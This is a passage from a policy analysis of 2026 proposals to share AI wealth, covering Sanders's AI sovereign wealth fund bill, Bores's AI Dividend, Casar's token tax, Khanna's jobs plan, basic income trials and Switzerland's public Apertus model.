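| Half of the companies, as in the bill | $7 trillion | 5% | about $1,030 |
| Half of the companies, with low dividends | $7 trillion | 0.5% | about $100 |
| 5% of the same companies | $0.7 trillion | 5% | about $100 |
| Fund large enough for $1,000 a month | $82 trillion | 5% | $12,000 |

A thousand dollars a year is useful, especially to a large family, but it is not enough to let anyone leave a bad job. Carrico wanted a basic income mainly because it would let people do that.

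The bill authorises Congress to spend 5% of the fund's average value, less running costs, on direct payments and a decent standard of living, including healthcare, education, housing and the environment. Congress would have to approve the money every year and decide how to divide it, so the bill does not guarantee the thousand dollars. If half went to healthcare, the cheque would fall to about $515.

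The bigger difficulty is where the cash would come from. A share produces money only when its owner sells it or the company pays a dividend. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*, the fund could not sell its shares, and Sanders expects to rely on dividends. He admitted that many AI firms make no profit. When reporters pressed him, Munis writes, he replied "We will see what happens" and added that the public would lose nothing because it would get the stock for free.

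Even profitable technology companies pay small dividends because they prefer to reinvest. *Silicon Valley Socialism*, a post on the policy blog Slightly Wonky, puts Sanders's 5% at about ten times the usual rate (Cameron, 2026). At the usual rate, each American would receive roughly $100. The commission could press the companies to pay more, but every shareholder gets the same dividend per share, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion for $350 billion to reach the fund. Much of that money would otherwise go into research and data centres. People who want AI to slow down may welcome this, but the shares would probably fall below the prices behind the $7 trillion estimate.

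Under the bill, no distribution "shall require" a sale of shares, though the commission might still be allowed to choose one. But if the fund sold 5% of its shares every year, its stake in each company would drop from 50% to about 30% within a decade, reducing its voting power. Cameron concludes that the government cannot keep both the control and the income. This seems right for today's AI laboratories, which spend whatever they can raise, but it is too strong as a general rule, since a mature company can pay good dividends to an owner who never sells.

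### Savers, company boundaries and the courts

The new shares would dilute the holdings of existing shareholders, including people with workplace retirement accounts and members of public pension funds. Axios asks whether this would take from the same average Americans the bill is supposed to help.

The effect on a person depends on how much stock they own. Zuckerman (2026) notes in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that seven technology companies make up about a third of the S&P 500, the index of large American companies that many retirement funds track. Someone with $100,000 in a fund that tracks the index therefore has about $33,000 in those seven companies and could lose up to half of it, or $16,500. The loss would be smaller if much of the companies' business did not count as AI. At $1,000 per person a year, a single saver would need more than sixteen years to recover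 $16,500, and a couple with two children would need about four.

Most households own far less stock than this. The richest tenth of American households own nearly nine-tenths of all the shares households hold, according to Federal Reserve figures. Most people would therefore gain more than they lose if the yearly payment were made, but many middle-class savers near retirement would not. The bill neither exempts nor compensates pension funds, though Congress could add a provision for them.

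The split between AI and other business raises a different problem. Axios compares it to separating online from offline business in 1998, a distinction that soon stopped making sense. Google uses AI to rank search results, choose advertisements and filter spam. The bill's definition of AI services covers developing, distributing or selling a large model, and it is unclear how much of Google's advertising income would count. The official summary says any business that buys more than $25 million of AI goods and services would have to report its purchases, to help the Treasury find the sales. This would reveal a contract between two companies, but not Google's use of its own model. The 90-day deadline is also far too short. AT&T needed two years to break up its telephone monopoly after agreeing to do so in January 1982.

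Opponents would sue, and two parts of the Constitution would help their case. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without just compensation, and the bill offers none. Ordinary taxes do not count as takings, which may be why Sanders wrote the transfer as a tax. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court ruled that the government owed raisin growers compensation for making them hand over part of their crop. Requiring a company to hand over half its stock looks similar. Defenders could reply that the raisin programme was not a tax, and that no shareholder would have to give up an existing share.

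The Constitution also requires Congress to divide any "direct" tax among the states in proportion to population, which would be unworkable here. The rule does not apply to excises, which are taxes on activities, and Sanders calls his tax an excise on AI activity. But a sceptical judge would notice that the amount owed depends on the company's ownership, not on how much AI business it does. The Court's conservative majority would probably accept at least one of these arguments.

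### A government that profits from what it regulates

Some of the most useful criticism comes from people who share the senator's aims. *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) is by Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and the security expert Bruce Schneier, who have written a book together on AI and democracy. They worry that a government with trillions of dollars in AI stock would want the stock to go up. It would have reasons to relax rules, tolerate the exploitation of workers and users, suppress competition, and promote AI where it does not belong. If Nvidia makes up a large part of the fund, they expect the fund's managers to support chip sales as keenly as any private investor.

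They cite Norway as a warning. Its wealth fund owns large stakes in oil companies, and they argue that dependence on those companies has inhibited the government from acting on climate change. The example is slightly inaccurate, because the fund invests only abroad, and Norway depends on oil mainly through taxes and the state's direct majority holding in Equinor, the national oil company. But Equinor supports their argument at least as well, since the state controls a company it also regulates.

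Critics on the right make a similar point. In the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, Kimball (2026) warns that the government would have a strong incentive to keep the companies from failing. In Leddy, DeHaven adds that the federal government already buys from AI companies, taxes them, investigates them and can prosecute them, so it could not remain neutral as a part-owner.

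Senator Sanders anticipated some of these objections. His bill bars the fund from using its money to rescue a failing company, bars the commissioners from owning AI stock, and does not require them to maximise returns. Wilkins and Tucker (2026) argue in *How Public Equity Can Promote a Revived American Democracy* that critics overlook the "civic dividends" of government stakes. And the government already has a financial interest in every profitable company, because it takes 21% of the profits in corporate tax.

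But these safeguards bind only the commission. Congress would face the worst temptation, because it would have up to $350 billion a year to spend from the fund. The bill doesn't stop Congress from bailing out an AI company with other money. Voters would also have an interest in keeping AI share prices high. If the whole payout went on cheques, a safety law that cut those prices by 10% would cost a family of four about $400 a year, and the companies' lobbyists would surely cite that loss when opposing the law.

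Nathan Sanders and Schneier would rather pursue the two aims separately, raising the money through taxes and influencing the technology through regulation and publicly run AI. The taxes could include Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed levy on data centres' energy use or a token tax on the use of AI models. Like shares, a tax gives the government some interest in the industry's growth, but it does not put officials on company boards. Taxation looks better if the only aim is to raise money, while shares make more sense if the aim is a vote inside the companies. Bernie Sanders wrote the part of the bill about votes with much more care than the part about cheques, which suggests that the votes matter more to him.

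### What Norway and Alaska can teach

Sanders cites Norway and Alaska as precedents, but their funds are very different from his. Norway set up its fund in 1990 to invest its petroleum revenue. Zuckerman values the fund at well over $2 trillion, or more than $390,000 per citizen, compared with about $20,600 per American in the Sanders fund. Norway's fund holds small stakes in thousands of companies worldwide so that Norwegians will still have an income when the oil runs out. The Sanders fund would put everything into one industry, on which American savers already depend heavily. Norway also uses its returns to help pay for the ordinary government budget instead of sending cheques to individuals.

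Alaska's Permanent Fund is closer to what Sanders has in mind. It has collected part of the state's oil money since 1976 and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. The fund holds $91 billion, according to *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers* (Schena, 2026), an article by a scholar of sovereign wealth funds at Tufts University. That is roughly $120,000 per resident, about six times what Sanders's fund would hold per head. Even so, the dividend was $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025, and the state set it at $1,200 for 2026. The dividends are this small because Alaska now uses most of what it withdraws from the fund to run the government.

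In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu tested whether the dividend makes people stop working. They compared Alaska with a weighted mixture of other states whose employment had followed a similar path before 1982. The share of people with jobs did not fall after the dividend began, but the share working part-time rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that some people chose to work less, while others found jobs because their neighbours had more to spend.

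Matthew Berman, an economist at the University of Alaska Anchorage, found that the dividend substantially reduced poverty among rural Indigenous Alaskans, especially among children and the elderly. The effect has weakened over time, and child poverty in these communities rose despite the payments.

Sanders's first cheque would be about the same size as Alaska's, so these studies are a good guide to its effects, and they give little reason to fear that people would quit their jobs. They cannot show what would happen if everyone received $1,000 a month.

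Alaska's politics may be the more useful lesson. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half to help close a budget deficit. Two years later, Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising larger dividends, and Alaskans have argued almost every year since about how to divide the money between dividends and schools. A national dividend would probably be just as hard to cut, which would help it last but make it difficult to use the money for something else later.

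Alaska's fund also copes better with bad years, because withdrawals are based on its average value over five years, which limits the effect of one crash. Sanders would use the monthly average of a single year, so the payment would rise and fall with AI share prices.

### OpenAI's offer and Trump's interest

The bill lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk as supporters of the general idea. This overstates Musk's position, because he has called for government cheques, not public ownership. OpenAI's April 2026 policy paper, *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*, did propose a "Public Wealth Fund" that could distribute its returns directly to citizens. Altman asked to meet Sanders in June, and told him the public should have equity in AI companies but that he could not support a 50% stake.

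Fortune (2026) reported that companies would donate shares to OpenAI's version of the fund and that industry sources expected a stake of 1% to 5%. In July, Moon (2026) cited a Financial Times report that Altman was floating the idea of a 5% stake in each of the leading companies.

A voluntary gift avoids the constitutional problem but would not pay for much. OpenAI was worth about $850 billion in June, so a 5% stake would be worth $42.5 billion. If a fund paid out 5% of that each year, each American would get about $6 a year. Even a 5% stake in every company in Sanders's estimate would provide only about $100 per person.

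A public stake might benefit the companies more than the public. *The State Buys In*, an analysis for large investors by Universal Asset Owners, notes that a government stake could make OpenAI harder to attack or to tax punitively, and asks whether the real purpose is to reduce the risk before the company sells shares to the public. Nathan Sanders and Schneier think AI billionaires expect to get back more in favourable policy than they give up in stock. An offer of 5%, with no sign of the board seats Bernie Sanders demands, fits that suspicion, because it would give the public a small interest in OpenAI's success and no say in how the company behaves. Bores proposes equity warrants, which would let the public buy shares later at a price fixed in advance.

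President Trump has shown more interest in public ownership than most Republicans. In February 2025 he ordered officials to plan a sovereign wealth fund, though DeHaven points out that only Congress can create one. Federal agencies then made about 30 investments, worth a total of $27 billion, in companies such as Intel and US Steel. Schena notes that the income from these holdings has no specified use, so none of it is reserved for people who lose their jobs to AI.

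In June 2026 Trump said that the public could essentially become "a partner" in AI companies. Vice President JD Vance also indicated support for government stakes. The cabinet had not agreed on a method. Munis cites a report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favoured a wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to put the shares into Trump Accounts, government-seeded investment accounts for children.

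### Public opinion and the bill's prospects

In July 2026 newspapers reported that 69% of Americans supported the Sanders plan. The figure comes from an online survey of 1,690 adults that the polling company Verasight carried out in June and paid for itself. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) explains that the company randomly gave respondents one of two versions of the question. Both asked about legislation to make AI companies transfer 50% of their stock "to a fund owned by the American public", but only one attributed the idea to Sanders.

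The version without Sanders's name drew 69% support, including 82% of Democrats and 59% of Republicans. With his name, support was 64% overall and 48% among Republicans. According to Webull, Sanders nevertheless wrote on X that 69% of Americans support "my bill". If each version went to about half the sample, the five-point overall gap is barely larger than chance could produce.

Either figure is very high for such a radical proposal. But the question described a free gift to the public, and did not mention pension savings, the forced break-up of companies, or government appointees on their boards. Support would probably fall once opponents advertised these. So although the result is good evidence that Americans like the idea of a share in AI, it does little to show that they want this bill.

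Sanders introduced the bill, S. 4825, without cosponsors, and Roll Call judged it unlikely to become law while Republicans control Congress. The rival plans look uncertain too. In October Cameron cited a Washington Sun report that Altman had privately denied any plan to give away 5%. When TIME asked Trump that month about taking a national stake, he answered, "I might. Maybe I could do that."

All of these plans would also depend on the price of AI shares. If the Sanders portfolio lost a quarter of its value, it would be worth $5.25 trillion and the yearly payment would drop to about $770. As Sanders says, the Treasury would lose no money it had paid in, but households that relied on the payment would have less to spend. Such a fall would weaken the case for funding a basic income with AI stock. It might also make AI companies more eager to have the government as a shareholder, because they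 would still need a lot of capital and private investors would probably be nervous.

Sanders's bill expires when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so he will have to introduce it again. Trump could veto it even if the new Congress passed it.

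## Income and work under automation: the Bores and Khanna plans

Even at its most generous, the Sanders fund would not pay enough to support someone who had lost a job to automation. In April 2026 Alex Bores and Ro Khanna, whom Hughes and McDermant count among their allies, proposed different ways to deal with such losses. Bores wanted a kind of insurance that would pay out once AI had visibly damaged the job market. Khanna wanted to keep people in work, by law where necessary. Hughes favours an unconditional basic income that starts small and grows over time.

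### Bores's insurance policy

Bores announced his "AI Dividend" on 20 April, while running for the House of Representatives. In Axios' *Alex Bores rolls out "AI dividend" plan to share AI wealth*, he compared it to fire insurance, which people buy without expecting their house to burn down. AI executives say they want to replace all human labour, and Bores thinks the government should be ready in case they succeed.

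The scheme would pay nothing until a trigger was met. In *AI Is Moving Fast*, an article for a New York civic group, Bores names three possible triggers: a sustained fall in labour-force participation (the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one), "wage compression" in the affected industries, or a rapid rise in AI-driven productivity without matching growth in jobs. The money would then go to direct payments, retraining and education, and public bodies that supervise AI.

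Bores wants economic conditions, "not political discretion", to trigger the payments. But he does not give a threshold for any trigger or say how large the payments would be, so whoever sets those numbers will have a great deal of discretion.

Bores would raise the money from a token tax, changes to the tax code and equity warrants in the leading AI companies. The warrants would let the government buy shares at a fixed price far above today's, so they would pay only if the companies do extremely well.

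Suppose a company has a billion shares worth $100 each and gives the government warrants to buy 50 million new shares at $300 each. If the shares rise to $250, the warrants are worthless, because nobody would pay $300 for a share that costs $250. If the shares reach $500, the government can buy 50 million of them for $15 billion, sell them for $25 billion and keep $10 billion.

| Later share price | Gain from the warrants | Per American, once |
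|---|---|---|
| $250 | nothing | nothing |
| $500 | $10 billion | about $29 |
| $1,000 | $35 billion | about $103 |

Existing shareholders would find this much easier to accept than the Sanders bill, since they would give up nothing unless they had already made very large gains. For the same reason, it would not raise much money. In the example, the shares have to rise tenfold before one company can fund a single payment of about $100 per person.

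The warrants would also be poor insurance against job losses, because their value depends on share prices, which reflect profit from any source. Bores writes that they would pay off only if the companies were "wildly successful at replacing human labor", but an AI company could also become enormously valuable by discovering drugs. If cheap competing models put millions of people out of work while driving AI companies' profits towards zero, the warrants would be worth nothing just when the scheme had to pay.

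### What a token tax would raise

A token tax brings in money from the start because it applies whenever a business pays to use AI. Bores calls his version "modest" and gives no rate. Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, included rates in a bill he introduced with two colleagues on 6 August 2026 (U.S. Congress, *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, 2026). A large AI company would owe 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more, according to Osmonbekov's *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (2026). Those rates would apply while unemployment is 5% or less, and they would rise as unemployment rises.

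A flat charge per token would be simpler but unfair. The AI Daily Brief summarises David Friedman's objection to a similar proposal from the investor Mark Cuban. Companies split text into tokens differently, and the same content can take two or three times as many tokens in Mandarin as in English. A million tokens might also produce spam or expensive legal analysis. Casar's bill avoids some of these problems by taxing value. In an interview exchange that TaxProf Blog reprinted, he said the second measure stops companies from escaping the tax by redefining a token.

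If a company earns $10 billion a year from AI, and its tokens would have cost $12 billion without discounts for large customers, the token measure gives $240 million and the revenue measure gives $300 million. The company pays the larger amount, $300 million. The token measure only determines the payment when the tokens' list-price value is more than one and a half times the revenue, as it might be for a company that gives most of its AI away.

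If the industry's taxable sales were $200 billion a year, also an assumed figure, the 3% rate would raise $6 billion, or about $18 per American. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has suggested a 3% tax on revenue from model use, which is some indication that the companies could accept it.

*Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from the office of Rep. Greg Casar, says the tax would also save jobs by helping to cancel the tax advantage of replacing people. At these rates it would save very few. For example, a firm that replaces a clerk on $60,000 a year with AI costing $10,000 stops paying $4,590 in employer payroll tax and, if the supplier passes on a 2% token tax, starts paying $200. The government would have to tax the AI at 46% to recover the lost payroll tax, and even then the firm would save $50,000 a year. A token tax can fund help for the clerk, but it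 can save the job only if the AI costs nearly as much as the clerk.

### Does the tax system favour machines?

Bores and Khanna both say that American tax law rewards companies for replacing people. The best-known evidence is *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which estimated that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5% to 33.5%, while the rate on software and equipment fell from about 20% in 2000 to about 10% in the 2010s and about 5% after the 2017 tax cuts.

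About half of the fall came from more generous depreciation rules. A company that buys a $1 million machine would once have deducted the cost from its taxable profits over several years. Deducting the full cost at once postpones its tax bill, which works like an interest-free loan from the government. In 2025, Congress made full first-year deductions permanent for most equipment.

Khanna describes the labour figure as tax that companies pay when they hire people. This is slightly imprecise, because the figure includes the workers' own income tax. But labour is still taxed more than machines, which can lead a company to automate when automation is wasteful. Suppose a worker costs $100 before tax and a machine that does the same job costs $105. If labour is taxed at 25% and machines at 5%, the worker costs the company $125 and the machine about $110. The company buys the machine, although it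 uses more of society's resources.

Acemoglu and colleagues calculated that the best tax rates would be about 18% on labour and 27% on capital, and that moving to them would raise employment by 4%. The gain in welfare would be much smaller, equal to 0.38% of consumption. Their model is based on the economy of the 2010s, before chatbots. The Tax Foundation, a think tank that generally favours lower taxes on investment, objects that the analysis leaves out the useful work people do after a machine takes over one of their tasks, as when a shop installs self-checkouts and the former cashier does other work there.

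A token tax also differs somewhat from the tax supported by the economists' model. If labour taxes could not be cut, the economists would add a tax on automation in tasks that people still do relatively well, and they found that it worked best alongside lower taxes on other capital. A token tax falls equally on AI that replaces a nurse and AI that helps a nurse notice a dangerous drug combination. Khanna would limit his token tax to businesses that use AI to displace labour, which fits the theory better but requires the tax office to determine why each job disappeared.

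### Would the AI Dividend have paid out in 2026?

Bores's triggers have the same problem, because labour-force participation falls for many reasons. It dropped from about 67% in 2000 to under 63% in 2015, largely because the population aged and a deep recession pushed people out of the job market. A trigger based on any sustained decline would have gone off years before ChatGPT existed. Counting only people aged 25 to 54 would remove most of the effect of retirement, but their participation in 2025 was close to its highest level in two decades.

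The productivity trigger would probably not have gone off either. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics found that output per hour rose by an unremarkable 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. Earlier that year, Dean Baker, an economist sceptical of mass job loss, had argued on The Real News Network that productivity would be rising fast if AI were eliminating jobs on a large scale. He said it had been weak for three quarters, though he admitted that the figures are volatile. This trigger can also give false alarms. In 2002 and 2003, for reasons unrelated to AI, American productivity grew by about 4% a year while employers were cutting jobs.

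HRD America reported unemployment of 4.0% in November 2026, with hiring stalled. The clearest sign of damage is among the young. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who study payroll records, reported that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. The evidence on young people is mixed, though, since Fortune (2026) put youth unemployment at 7.6% in April, down from a peak of 9.2% the year before.

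A loss like this would barely change national averages. If two million young people would normally hold such jobs (an assumed figure), a 19% shortfall is 380,000 people, or about 0.2% of the American labour force. The wage trigger might miss them too, because the same economists' first study, in 2025, found much more damage to employment than to pay. "Wage compression" also needs a definition, because economists usually use the term to mean a narrowing gap between high and low pay. That happened after the pandemic and benefited cleaners and cooks.

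The AI Dividend would almost certainly have paid nothing in 2026 under any thresholds strict enough to avoid false alarms. That may be appropriate for insurance against mass unemployment, but it doesn't help a 23-year-old who cannot get a first job as a programmer.

A scheme that helped only people displaced by AI would have to identify them. *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts*, from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, questions whether anyone can do this reliably. A Tax Foundation commentary in Fortune (2026) points out that many layoffs attributed to AI happened at companies that were in financial trouble or had overhired in 2021 and 2022. It recommends improving ordinary unemployment insurance, which covers layoffs whatever their cause. Bores would not need to identify displaced individuals because he would pay Americans generally, but he would still have to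 measure "AI-driven" productivity to know when to start.

Casar's bill needs no such judgement because his tax follows the unemployment rate, but this means an ordinary recession would raise the tax too. The unemployment rate also leaves out people who have given up looking for work, whom Bores's participation trigger would count.

### Khanna's plan to protect work

Khanna argues that the companies in his district owe the country something for the public research they were built on. Khanna (2026), in *AI for the People*, a manifesto published in The Nation on 8 April, sets out seven principles:

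1. Keep humans in charge of automated work, beginning with truck driving.
2. Make every large company bargain with its workers over automation.
3. End the tax advantage of machines over people, and pay every American a yearly "data dividend".
4. Create a Future Workforce Administration to employ people in public service.
5. Make data centres pay their full electricity bills, use cleaner power and provide jobs and computing to the places around them.
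6. Stop platforms from using algorithms to spread hate, and repeal Section 230, the law that shields them from liability for what users post.
7. Set up a federal AI agency and require independent checks of advanced models.

The rule for trucks is the most restrictive. Khanna counts 3.6 million truck drivers and says they must stay in charge of self-driving trucks, "just as pilots must still fly our planes". Passengers want pilots on board because they might save lives in an emergency. But Khanna accepts that self-driving trucks improve safety, so he has to defend the requirement mainly as a way to protect jobs.

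Keeping drivers who are no longer needed would be an expensive way to support them. If all 3.6 million drivers became unnecessary and each earned $55,000 (an assumed average), keeping them would cost almost $200 billion a year, which everyone who buys goods would pay through freight charges. The waste would be smaller because many drivers also load, inspect and repair. But a technoprogressive should find it strange to require a person to spend weeks away from home watching a machine drive. The government could let companies automate as drivers retire, and pay the remaining drivers to leave.

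Bargaining is more flexible because workers and employers can decide which uses of AI help them. Khanna wants displaced workers to move into new roles and share the gains through higher wages, profit sharing and shorter working weeks. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, so he would also rely on elected worker representatives, like those on German works councils.

In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues found that when German factories installed robots, existing workers mostly kept jobs at the same plants and took on new tasks. Manufacturing jobs declined, but new service jobs made up for them, and the burden fell mainly on young people entering the job market. If AI also first hurts people who can't get hired, bargaining by a company's existing employees will not help them.

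Khanna modelled the Future Workforce Administration on the Works Progress Administration, the New Deal agency that employed about eight million people between 1935 and 1943. The new agency's recruits would build, teach, look after children and old people, and work on science and clean energy. He would also add 1,000 trade schools and technical institutes. In *Catching Up With Ro Khanna* (Krugman, 2026), an interview with the economist Paul Krugman, Khanna put the cost of a version for young people at about $50 billion a year and said a token tax could cover it.

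If each job cost $50,000 including equipment and supervision, $50 billion would pay for a million of them. That is a serious programme, since roughly four million Americans turn 18 each year and most would not want a place. The funding is less convincing, because the token tax would need a rate of 25%, not 3%, to raise $50 billion from the assumed $200 billion of taxable AI sales. The manifesto adds a "modest wealth tax" as a second source.

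Khanna does not say how much the data dividend would pay. Every $100 per American would cost $34 billion a year. Someone would also have to decide whether people who post constantly are owed more than people who stay offline. Equal payments would amount to a very small basic income. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a data dividend in 2019, but the state has never paid one.

### A basic income without conditions

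Khanna does not think such an income is enough. He told Krugman that he opposed "just taxing and giving everyone a check and saying work doesn't matter". Krugman agreed that the usual amounts are too small to live on and no substitute for meaningful work. Casar similarly argues that Americans want "to work hard at jobs worth doing". On this point Khanna is much closer to traditional social democrats than to Hughes.

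Hughes's basic income has a practical advantage over Bores's plan because people would already be receiving payments when a crisis came, and nobody would have to prove that AI had caused the crisis. But it is far more expensive than anything in the other two plans. Each $100 a month for 340 million people would cost about $408 billion a year, roughly eight times the cost of Khanna's jobs programme.

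OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped to fund, ran the largest American trial of recent years on how people behave when they receive regular cash. From late 2020 it gave 1,000 low-income people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois $1,000 a month for three years, and gave 2,000 similar people $50 a month for comparison. The larger payment raised recipients' household income by about 40% on average.

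In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Eva Vivalt and colleagues reported that recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group and were 2 percentage points less likely to be working. Excluding the payments, their yearly income was about $1,500 lower. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. These reductions are modest but larger than advocates had hoped. Alaska's much smaller dividend did not reduce the share of people in work.

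Carrico hopes that a basic income would strengthen workers' bargaining power. Vivalt and colleagues asked detailed questions about pay, conditions and flexibility, and found no improvement in the quality of recipients' jobs. This counts against the simplest version of Carrico's argument, in which individuals use the money to hold out for a better job. The study did not test the version in which every worker has the income and employers have to respond, because 1,000 people scattered across two large states cannot force any employer to raise wages.

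In 2017 and 2018, Finland's government paid 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people €560 a month, about as much as their basic unemployment benefit, and let them keep it if they found work. Participation was compulsory, so the group was not limited to people who were keen to join. In the first year, their employment was no different from that of other unemployed people. In the second, they worked 78 days on average, about six more than the comparison group, though a change in the benefit rules that year makes the difference hard to interpret. They also reported being more satisfied with their lives. The experiment is good evidence that unemployed people do not need the threat of losing benefits to look for work, but it gave them little extra money.

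The American charity GiveDirectly has come closer to a universal scheme. In 2018 it began paying every adult in certain Kenyan villages about $22.50 a month, for twelve years in some villages and two in others. Adults in a third group of villages got about $500 at once. About 23,000 people in 195 villages received money, and researchers compared them with 100 villages that got none. Abhijit Banerjee and colleagues reported in 2023 that recipients did not work less overall, although many moved from paid labour into businesses of their own. People promised twelve years of payments started more businesses than people promised two, even though both had received the same amount by then.

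This last finding is a reason for caution about every short trial, because people plan around how long they expect the money to last. Few would leave a career or turn down training for an income that ends in three years. A German trial that reported in 2025 had the same limitation. It paid 122 people €1,200 a month for three years, and they kept working about 40 hours a week, like the comparison group.

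Outside donors or ordinary government budgets also paid for all these trials, so nobody's taxes rose noticeably. A national scheme at $1,000 a month would need very large taxes, which could change how much people work more than the payments do. Landlords might raise rents if every tenant had more money. The trials also took place where employers still wanted workers, so they can show whether people stop working when they get cash, but not what happens if AI leaves people who want work unable to find it.

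In an essay that Roll Call quoted, Amodei wrote that if AI permanently lowered the demand for labour, a large part of the workforce would probably need long-term income support. Khanna thinks there will still be plenty for people to do. For the next decade or so he is probably right, because old people will need care and public buildings will need repair even if AI can write contracts. In that case, his public jobs would help somebody who has just lost a salary more than a small basic income would. They would do less for a carer, a student or someone too ill to work, and they would become less useful if machines got better at care and repairs. Hughes's basic income would at least reach all of these people, even if the payments were small.

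### How the plans fared in 2026

Bores lost the Democratic primary for his Manhattan seat on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, who won with 39% of the vote. Rogelberg (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, reports that political committees favouring AI safety rules, including one backed by Anthropic, spent $19 million to support Bores. Leading the Future, a committee tied to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and to Andreessen's venture capital firm, spent $8 million against him.

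The result was not a clear victory for the accelerationists, who were outspent by more than two to one. Lasher was already the favourite, and Michael Bloomberg, a former mayor of New York, gave $10 million to support him. After winning, Lasher promised to pursue much the same AI rules as Bores and told both groups of companies that he would not take his cues from them. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) likewise concluded that the result was no simple success for AI money. The result also doesn't show what voters thought of the AI Dividend. In a national survey that Rogelberg cites, voters ranked AI 29th in importance out of 39 issues.

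Khanna won his own primary easily, but the California billionaire tax he campaigned for, Proposition 40, failed in November. According to the Hoover Institution's *CA Decides*, it would have been a one-time tax of 5% on the entire fortune of any resident worth at least $1.1 billion, with a lower rate for those worth between $1 billion and $1.1 billion. Most of the money would have gone to healthcare, to make up for federal cuts. Khanna told Krugman that about 250 people with a combined $2 trillion would have paid $100 billion.

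Opponents warned that billionaires would leave and the state would lose their future income tax. The drafters had tried to prevent this by taxing any billionaire who lived in California on 1 January 2026, even if they moved away afterwards. Khanna added that billionaires supplied only about 2.5% of the state's general fund and that large amounts of venture capital were still coming in. His figures are a fairly good answer to the fear of immediate ruin. But a billionaire who expected the "one-time" tax to return would still have a reason to leave, and the healthcare union behind the measure has since confirmed that it plans to try again in 2028.

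Voters rejected Proposition 40 by 52.8% to 47.2%. Hwang (2026), in *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax. It worked*, reports that opponents outspent supporters by more than ten to one. In such a narrow defeat, money surely mattered, but so did a split among Democrats. Governor Newsom opposed the tax from the beginning, as did the state's largest teachers' union.

On the same day, Californians narrowly passed Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. Legislators cannot override it, so the union would have to persuade voters both to repeal the ban and to approve a new tax. However, ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) notes that Californians also extended a higher tax on incomes above $371,000. Washington voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters adopted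 higher rates for high earners.

High-income taxes are therefore a safer way to pay for Khanna's jobs or Hughes's basic income, at least at state level. They also bring in money every year, whereas the $100 billion from Proposition 40 would have paid for Khanna's national jobs programme for only two years. But an income tax collects nothing from a founder who never sells shares, and the largest AI fortunes consist mostly of shares.

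## Publicly owned AI: Switzerland's Apertus and California's CalCompute

A government can pay for its own AI instead of taxing AI companies or taking shares in them. Public AI means models or computing capacity that a public body owns, funds or runs for general use. Hughes calls for experiments with public AI in his 2025 agenda. Switzerland has produced a language model, Apertus, and California has passed a law to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute. Neither the Swiss developers nor the California legislators present their project as technoprogressive.

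### How Switzerland built a language model

Switzerland's two federal technology universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL in Lausanne, released Apertus (Latin for "open") in September 2025 together with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). It comes in two versions, with 70 billion and 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts).

Public institutions funded Apertus through the Swiss AI Initiative, a research programme that started with over 10 million hours on the supercomputing centre's GPUs, the chips that do most AI calculations. The ETH Board, which oversees the federal universities, added 20 million Swiss francs for 2025 to 2028, according to its *ETH Zurich and EPFL enhance collaboration to boost AI in Switzerland*. The computing time and the money also support other models.

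*Apertus*, the project's technical report (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), explains that the larger model learned by predicting the next token in 15 trillion tokens of text, with more mathematics and computer code towards the end. The main run used up to 4,096 GPUs at once and about 6 million GPU hours. It took roughly 5 gigawatt-hours of electricity, about what 1,100 Swiss households use in a year, and 6.74 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about two-thirds of the threshold for a large model in the Sanders bill.

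Many models that companies describe as open are only "open-weight", meaning that anyone can download the trained model's parameters, or weights, but the company keeps its training data and code private. Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen are examples. The Swiss team released Apertus's weights along with its training code, copies of the model from different stages of training, its tests, and the scripts that rebuild the training data. Outsiders can therefore find out whether a particular newspaper's website was used to train Apertus.

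### Copyright and languages

The Swiss team gave writers some of the control that Hughes thinks they deserve. Websites use a file called robots.txt to list pages that automated collectors should not visit. In January 2025 the team checked these files for up to two million of the largest sites and removed the text of any site that blocked AI collectors, including text that others had gathered as far back as 2013. This reduced the English data by about 8% and the rest by about 4%.

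The absence of such a file counted as consent, so a pirated novel on a site without one could have stayed in the training data. No author was paid, though the model is free and there are no profits to share.

The team also tried to stop Apertus from reproducing its training text word for word. During training, they excluded about one token in fifty from the prediction task. The model still received those tokens as input but did not learn to produce them, so an attempt to reproduce a passage should go wrong at these gaps. The preceding 50 tokens determine where each gap falls, so identical passages always have the same gaps.

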